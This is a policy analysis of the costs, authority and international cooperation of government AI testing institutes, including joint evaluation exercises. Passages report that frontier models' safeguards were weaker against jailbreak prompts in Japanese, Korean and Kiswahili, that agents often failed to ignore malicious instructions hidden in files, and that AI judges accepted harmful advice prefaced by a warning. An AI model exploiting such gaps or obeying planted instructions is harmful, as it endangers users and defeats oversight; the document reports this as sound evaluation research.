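The first row comes from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, an academic project. Some tests are even cheaper. *DecisionBench* (2026) compared 11 agents for $8,824, or about $800 each. Others cost more. *OSWorld-Pro* (2026), which tests how well models operate a computer, mentions costs of up to thousands of dollars per model for a single run of an earlier, similar benchmark. It suggests that this is one reason the earlier researchers ran each model only once.

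However, a single run can overstate an agent's reliability. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* cites a customer-service test on which success fell from 60% in a single run to 25% when the agent had to succeed eight times in a row. Running the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's tests eight times would cost about $320,000. The US institute could still afford that 17 times a year on $5.7 million. The article also says that AI safety institutes now reach their budget limits before their technical ones, but it bases this on prices, not on any institute's accounts.

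Longer tasks could raise the cost. AISI's *More compute, more capability* compared the tokens that models used on hacking and software engineering tests with the time a skilled human would need. The two rose roughly in proportion. A one-minute task took thousands of tokens, an hour-long task took millions, and a week's work took billions.

A tester who uses too few tokens will underestimate the best models. When AISI raised the token limit on its narrow cyber tasks from 2.5 million to 50 million, the length of task that the leading models could complete 80% of the time rose from roughly 2 hours to 14, measured by the time a human expert would need. No model finished The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million tokens.

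In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, almost doubling the usual computing limit on one software benchmark raised scores by only 0.3 percentage points, but on the cyber tasks all ten models were still improving at the highest limit. The US institute can therefore save money by limiting computing on some tests, but probably not on tests of hacking, one of the main subjects in its mandate.

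Suppose the institute had 100 week-long tasks, gave each model five attempts at each, and used a billion tokens per attempt. At the price AISI paid for Claude Opus 4.6, that would cost $425,000 per model, and the whole annual computing budget would cover 13 models. At three billion tokens per attempt, it would cover four. *Beyond Final Scores* found that GPT-5.5 did almost as well as Claude Opus 4.7 for less than a fifth of the cost, but an institute that wants to know what Opus can do couldn't save money by testing GPT-5.5 instead.

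This is still a distant problem, because somebody would first have to build 100 such tasks. Zero Energy alone took AISI five months to build, so the institute would be short of test builders long before it was short of computing. Prices may also fall, and developers may let the institute use their models for free.

Secure computing is a more immediate difficulty, because the institute would need its own well-protected machines to study a closed model's weights. The Federation of American Scientists memo cites an estimate that 128 to 512 advanced chips would be enough. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* uses a commercial rate of $2.50 an hour for each Nvidia H100. At that rate, running the chips continuously would cost between $2.8 million and $11.2 million a year. That is half to twice IFP's computing budget, and it excludes the cost of protection against foreign spies.

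So 8% for computing looks adequate for tests run over a developer's connection in 2026, but too little for an institute that holds model weights or runs many week-long tasks. Even then, doubling the computing budget would add only $5.7 million to the $84 million estimate, which is much more sensitive to the number of staff.

### The $850 million comparison

IFP also claims that the US institute would receive $850 million a year if it got the same share of total government spending as Britain's. In the published estimate, IFP does not specify which spending totals it used.

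Britain's public spending is about £1.4 trillion a year. The US federal government spends about $7.4 trillion, and federal, state and local governments together spend roughly $11.5 trillion. The table shows what the United States would spend if it devoted the same share of public spending to this work as Britain does, for three versions of AISI's budget.

| AISI's annual budget | Share of US federal spending | Share of spending by all US governments |
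|---|---|---|
| £60 million (planned for 2026/27) | $317 million | $493 million |
| £66 million (2025/26) | $349 million | $542 million |
| £100 million (start-up money from 2023) | $529 million | $821 million |

The right-hand column is the fairer comparison, because the British total includes schools, police and other services that American states and cities mostly pay for. That column gives about $490 million based on AISI's planned budget. Scaling by GDP instead gives about $620 million.

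Only the £100 million comes near IFP's figure, and it was never an annual budget. The extra £120 million AISI received in October 2026 can't explain the claim, because IFP had already published its estimate. The $850 million therefore seems too high by at least $300 million. IFP is right that Britain spends a much larger share, but that reflects Britain's priorities more than the US institute's needs. The tasks IFP itself lists would cost a tenth of the $850 million.

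### Other testers, and money without authority

Private evaluators such as METR and Irregular already do work that the institute might otherwise have to do. Using them more would not necessarily shrink the budget, because the government would have to pay them. IFP's full version sets aside about $7 million a year for contracts and grants, which could grow as the number of employees fell. The government would still need some specialists of its own to decide what to buy and to check the results.

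Work by other agencies is a better reason to lower the estimate. If the NSA does the classified cyber tests, the institute doesn't need a second team for them. But some of the cost then moves into the NSA's secret budget, so the institute's funding gap would look smaller even if the government spent just as much. The America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* recommends that Congress increase funding for both the testing institute and the Bureau of Emerging Threats, and give them "interagency levers", or ways to influence other agencies.

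Transformer argues that more money, even as much as AISI has, might not give the institute the authority to do its job. The export controls of June 2026 support this, because the institute had apparently tested Anthropic's model beforehand, and the test failed to influence the decision for reasons other than a lack of money. A larger budget also would not have prevented the removal of Collin Burns or the order to stop publishing.

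Giving the institute more authority would cost very little by comparison. The Federation of American Scientists memo proposes making the institute's director the principal adviser on AI risks to the president and the National Security Council, with the right to call emergency meetings. It also suggests that the White House study whether the institute needs legal powers to obtain information or access to models. Congress could do much of this without increasing the budget.

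An adviser with direct access to the president still needs results to report, and a small team may not finish its tests within the June order's 30-day limit, especially if several companies release models at once. Extra staff and computing would help with that whatever the institute's legal position, but they would do less for the $10.2 million group of tasks that includes sharing findings. If the limits on publication remain, part of that money would pay for reports that only officials can read.

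## Separate national testing or shared testing

To assess how dangerous a frontier model is, a government can test the model itself, specialise in one part of the work, or rely on another country's results. Most members of the international network of testing bodies combine these approaches.

Duplication means two bodies run much the same test on the same model. This can be wasteful, but scientists also repeat tests deliberately to see whether a result holds up. Under specialisation, the bodies divide the work, so one might build cyber tests while another checks a model's answers in Korean. Mutual recognition means a government accepts a foreign body's result as if its own staff had produced it. Governments do this for many ordinary products, but no such agreement is publicly known for frontier models.

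### The international network

Gina Raimondo, then the US commerce secretary, launched the network at the Seoul summit in May 2024. Its founding document, the Seoul Statement, called for institutes whose work would be complementary and compatible. CSIS noted at the time that the statement listed things members "may" do, such as sharing resources and developing tests together, but set no specific goals.

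The ten initial members were the United States, Britain, the EU, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, Canada, France, Kenya and Australia. They first met in November 2024 in San Francisco, where they signed a mission statement and reviewed their first joint test. The meeting also brought more than $11 million for research on AI-generated content, according to *UK, US, EU Authorities Gather in San Francisco to Discuss AI Safety* (Jackson, 2024).

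In December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego, the group became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as its coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* presents the change as a renewed focus on the science of testing. Hersey and Yoo (2025), in *Global AI safety network latest to drop ‘safety’ from name*, group the network with the national institutes that had already dropped the word "safety". The new name describes the network's earlier work fairly well, because its joint exercises always focused more on methods than on the danger of any one model.

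The members met again in India in February 2026 and in Seoul that July. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists the same ten members and announces the network's first guidance on best practice. It advises outside evaluators on how to choose benchmarks, make results comparable, bring out a model's full abilities and keep proper logs. The network planned to work on tests of AI agents next.

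The United States is still a member, but it is hard to tell how much it takes part. It hosted the San Diego meeting, and NIST (2026) wrote in February that its institute would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the network. But the United States did not join the latest published joint exercise, in July 2025, and AISI's account of the Seoul meeting doesn't name the members who attended.

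### What the joint tests involved

The closest cooperation has been between the British and American institutes. In late 2024 they jointly tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. *First steps for world’s AI safety bodies overshadowed by US, UK uncertainty* (Hersey, 2024) counted the Claude test among the first real signs of collaboration, though there were already doubts about the American institute's future. The two institutes worked together again on Kimi K3 in July 2026.

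The whole network has published three exercises. They mostly used open-weight models, so the testers rarely needed a developer's permission.

| Exercise | Models | Subject | Who ran the models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot, November 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B | Mathematics, reading, 14 languages | United States, Britain, Singapore |
| Languages and cyber, February 2025 | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B in the language part | Safeguards in ten languages; cyber abilities | Singapore and Britain, with separate runs by Japan and Australia |
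| Agents, July 2025 | Unnamed open and closed models | Leaks of private information, fraud, cyber abilities | Singapore, Britain, France, South Korea, Australia, EU AI Office |

Singapore ran the main tests for the language exercise. The members translated more than 6,000 prompts on subjects such as violent crime, privacy and jailbreaks, and native speakers judged the answers. Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*, report that on average 85.1% of one model's answers and 73.7% of the other's were acceptable. Safeguards were usually slightly weaker in languages other than English. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one of the models gave acceptable answers to only about half of the jailbreak prompts.

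The testers also had another AI model mark the answers. Its marks differed from the human judges' on 18.9% of the Japanese answers and 15% of the Telugu ones. Often the tested model had given a warning followed by harmful advice, and the AI judge accepted the answer because of the warning.

Singapore led the part of the agent exercise that covered leaks and fraud. An agent passed if it refused a harmful task, ignored malicious instructions hidden in a file, or completed a harmless task safely. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that the two agents passed only about 46% and 23% of the time on average. These figures partly measure incompetence, because agents often failed by bungling harmless tasks. AI judges did worse than in the earlier exercise, disagreeing with humans in 15% to 41% of cases, depending on the judge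 and the language.

Britain led the cyber part, in which its institute, Australia and the EU AI Office ran the same two sets of capture-the-flag tasks to check that their set-ups matched. Each then changed different settings, which is specialisation on a small scale. The choice of task set affected success far more than anything else, while rewording the instructions or removing one of the agent's tools made no significant difference.

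The models tested in this work gained almost nothing from budgets above a million tokens, unlike the newer models in AISI's later cyber tests.

### Why three teams got different scores

The pilot is the best evidence on what happens when several bodies run the same test. Teams from the United States, Britain and Singapore ran the same public benchmarks on Llama 3.1 and met every week to compare results. The benchmarks were already too easy to reveal much about the model, but the teams mainly wanted to know whether they would get the same scores.

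On GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, Singapore's team first measured a score of 89.9% and the American team 96.4%, although both had given the same model the same eight worked examples. The teams shared their code and logs to find the cause, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*. Their software extracted the final answer from the model's text in different ways, and they had set different limits on how much the model could write while reasoning. Singapore's corrected score was 96.2%.

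The scores on SQuAD2.0, a reading test in which some questions have no answer, differed even more. On a combined measure of precision and recall, the American team got 82.7, Singapore 77.5 and Britain 73.3. This gap came from the teams' instructions to the model rather than from a bug. The American team had asked the model to reason step by step and had spent extra time improving its instructions, while the others used basic ones.

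The British and American teams reported margins of error under half a point, yet their scores were 9.4 points apart. Such margins usually cover only chance variation, not the effect of the testers' choices. A government with only one of these reports would have seen a precise-looking score without knowing that another competent team would get a very different one.

Mutual recognition is difficult because two bodies can accept each other's results only if they agree on how hard to test a model, or at least disclose how hard they tested it. The network's 2026 guidance covers this, but it is advice to evaluators and doesn't oblige any government to accept a foreign result.

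### The case for national bodies

The argument for separate national testing has four main premises, which support quite different amounts of it.

One argument for separate national testing is that states hold secrets they won't share, sometimes even with close allies, such as which details of a weapon are dangerous or where their own networks are weak. If a test depends on that knowledge, only the government that has it can run the test. This argument is strong for the United States and Britain but weaker for a country with few such secrets. It also justifies separate testing only for the tests that depend on secrets, since the same government could use someone else's results for ordinary cyber tests.

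UK AISI reports that Canada's institute argued in 2026 for as much openness as possible between evaluators, but accepted that they should withhold dangerous test data and details of jailbreaks. Sharing will therefore probably be incomplete in some of the areas where governments most want answers.

Another premise is that risks differ from place to place. The exercise on languages supports this, and the differences include law as well as language. Canada's team judged the Cantonese answers by the law that applies to Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. Some prompts meant to test for misuse no longer made sense under that law. For example, T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* was already out of copyright in Canada. A British or Singaporean tester might have marked a legal answer as a failure.

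The same could be true of infrastructure. AISI's cyber ranges imitate particular kinds of network, so a country whose banks or power stations use different systems can't judge its own risk directly from the results. None of the joint exercises is known to have tested this.

However, countries can contribute local knowledge without each running the models. In the exercise on languages, most members judged answers that Singapore had generated. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) objects that whoever runs an exercise also tends to control what counts as harm and how to score it. For the exercise on agents, Kenya's team wrote ten tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation. Singapore ran them on its own platform and scored them by its own rules, and no public record shows that Kenya could run them again.

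Adan and colleagues call this a "control gap", which more resources on the same terms would not close. They worked from published documents, so they can't tell whether Kenya wanted a larger role. Canada, a much richer country, has no documented model runs in the exercises either, which suggests money isn't the whole explanation. The objection matters most for a country whose main worries differ from those of the countries in charge.

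A government also needs people who understand test results well enough to advise on its own decisions. Someone has to tell a minister whether a score of 73 instead of 83 means that the model is safer or that the tester tried less hard. In the pilot, the teams found the answer in code and logs, which few people can interpret without having run such tests themselves. This is a reason for every country that intends to act on test results to have at least a small technical team, but it doesn't justify ten full laboratories.

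The last premise is that a second body can catch the first one's errors, as happened with Singapore's mathematics score. The benefit shrinks quickly with each additional body. Suppose each had a one in ten chance of missing a dangerous ability, and their mistakes were unrelated. A second body would lower the chance that the ability goes unnoticed by nine percentage points, to 1%, and a third would lower it by less than one point, to 0.1%.

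Testing bodies often make related mistakes because their testers use the same software and read the same guidance. A second body that copied the first one's code would be a poor check on the first. The pilot teams used different platforms, Britain's Inspect and Singapore's Moonshot, so comparing their results took more work but was also more useful.

### The case against ten of everything

Access to unreleased models is already scarce. If ten governments all asked for a model with its safeguards off, the developer would have to arrange ten sets of security measures and answer ten sets of questions in the few weeks before release. The developer might well agree to one or two requests and refuse the rest. CSIS similarly argued about regulation that proving a product is safe by ten measures in ten jurisdictions is inefficient and often too expensive.

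Specialists are scarce too. If every member of the network built its own version of AISI's Zero Energy range, it would take ten times as much specialist work, and models might solve the new versions immediately, as they did the original. CSIS hoped the network would instead let governments pool their research and avoid duplicating work.

The objection to repeating tests is weaker, because most of the cost of a test comes from building it rather than running it. It therefore makes sense for countries to build tests together and repeat some of the runs.

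The network has started to share tests. The cyber part of the exercise on agents used a version of the Cybench tasks that the US institute had published, even though the United States didn't take part. But sharing a test makes its questions more likely to end up in a model's training data. A fault in the shared code could also give every country the same wrong answer, and their agreement would make that answer look more reliable. It would be safer to share most tests and have a second body build its own for the most serious risks.

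Some people want to go much further towards shared testing. Finlay (2026), in *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few*, compares AI with aviation, where a UN agency replaced differing national rules with a common framework. Finlay, who heads the non-profit Partnership on AI, wants to link the network with the UN's scientific panel on AI, so that more of the world has a say in what evaluators measure. That would address part of Adan and colleagues' complaint. In aviation, though, countries follow international standards but their own authorities still certify aircraft and can ground them.

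### A small country without a frontier developer

A government with $5 million a year for testing and no leading AI company of its own could pay for 11 people, at the Institute for Progress's estimate of the full cost per employee in Washington. It could hire more where salaries are lower, but still not enough to build cyber ranges, try to break models' safeguards and keep up with every new model.

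Such a country would do best to leave most tests of unreleased models to others, since it is unlikely to get access to them. Its own staff could rerun some of the shared tests on public models, check the languages its people speak and advise ministers on foreign results. In an essay for the network, France's INESIA recommends that evaluators with few resources first ask which decision a test will inform and what result would change it. They can then start with a light test and do more thorough testing only if they find something.

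A country can join shared testing before it has an institute, as Australia did when it ran models in both 2025 exercises months before announcing its own. For the exercise on agents, it relied on researchers from CSIRO's Data61, the Gradient Institute, the University of New South Wales and two specialist companies, according to the Australian Department of Industry's *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains*. This worked well for an occasional exercise, but a government can't be sure that outside researchers will be free when it has an urgent question.

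Kenya is a harder case. It has published little about its institute, but Adan and colleagues credit the institute with a permanent team and a mandate lasting several years, and Kenyan staff co-wrote both 2025 reports. Adan and colleagues found no record of dedicated computing, though modest tests can require little computing power. They describe a Ugandan group, Sunbird AI, that needed only about 20 hours on high-end chips for a study of speech recognition. Testing a large frontier model would need much more.

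Access to closed models can be a bigger problem than computing power. When the African research community Masakhane tested OpenAI's and Anthropic's models in six African languages, it relied partly on free credits from OpenAI, and several team members worked for OpenAI. The team published its results independently, but a provider can withdraw such support. A small institute that pays for its own access is safer, though the company can still close its account.

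Adan and colleagues propose that each participant in a joint exercise get direct access to the models and lead at least one part of the work. Each participant would also be free, under their proposal, to publish separately and keep using the tests it helped build. For a country like Kenya, these terms would probably be worth more than a full set of tests of its own. The lead institutes would have to give up some control and spend time supporting less experienced teams.

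### When a large member stops publishing

A country can rely on others' testing only as long as they report what they find. The reported stop on the US institute's publications in June 2026 partly tested this. A country that had depended on the institute for information about new American models would have learned little, because most of the institute's reports on particular models were about Chinese ones. It would have learned much more by following AISI.

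If the American institute still shared results with close allies, governments may have lost less than the public did, though nothing is publicly known about such sharing. Members that are not close allies would be the most likely to go without the results.

The institute's published methods remained useful. Other countries had already used its cyber code without its involvement, and the network's 2026 guidance builds on a NIST document about benchmark tests. Methods also tend to last longer than results, which lose much of their value when the next model comes out. A testing body that publishes its methods therefore gives other countries some protection in case it later stops publishing.

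Losing Britain's results would be much worse. AISI ran models in all three joint exercises, maintains Inspect, coordinates the network and publishes far more about American models than any other member. Singapore also ran models in all three, and South Korea's institute has tested dozens of public models, so other bodies have some of the necessary skills. But neither is known to have tested unreleased American models, and South Korea has published little.

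To fix this, other countries would need at least one more body that sees models before release and is free to publish what it finds, not simply more testing bodies. The US institute has the necessary access, so its silence harms other countries as well as Americans.
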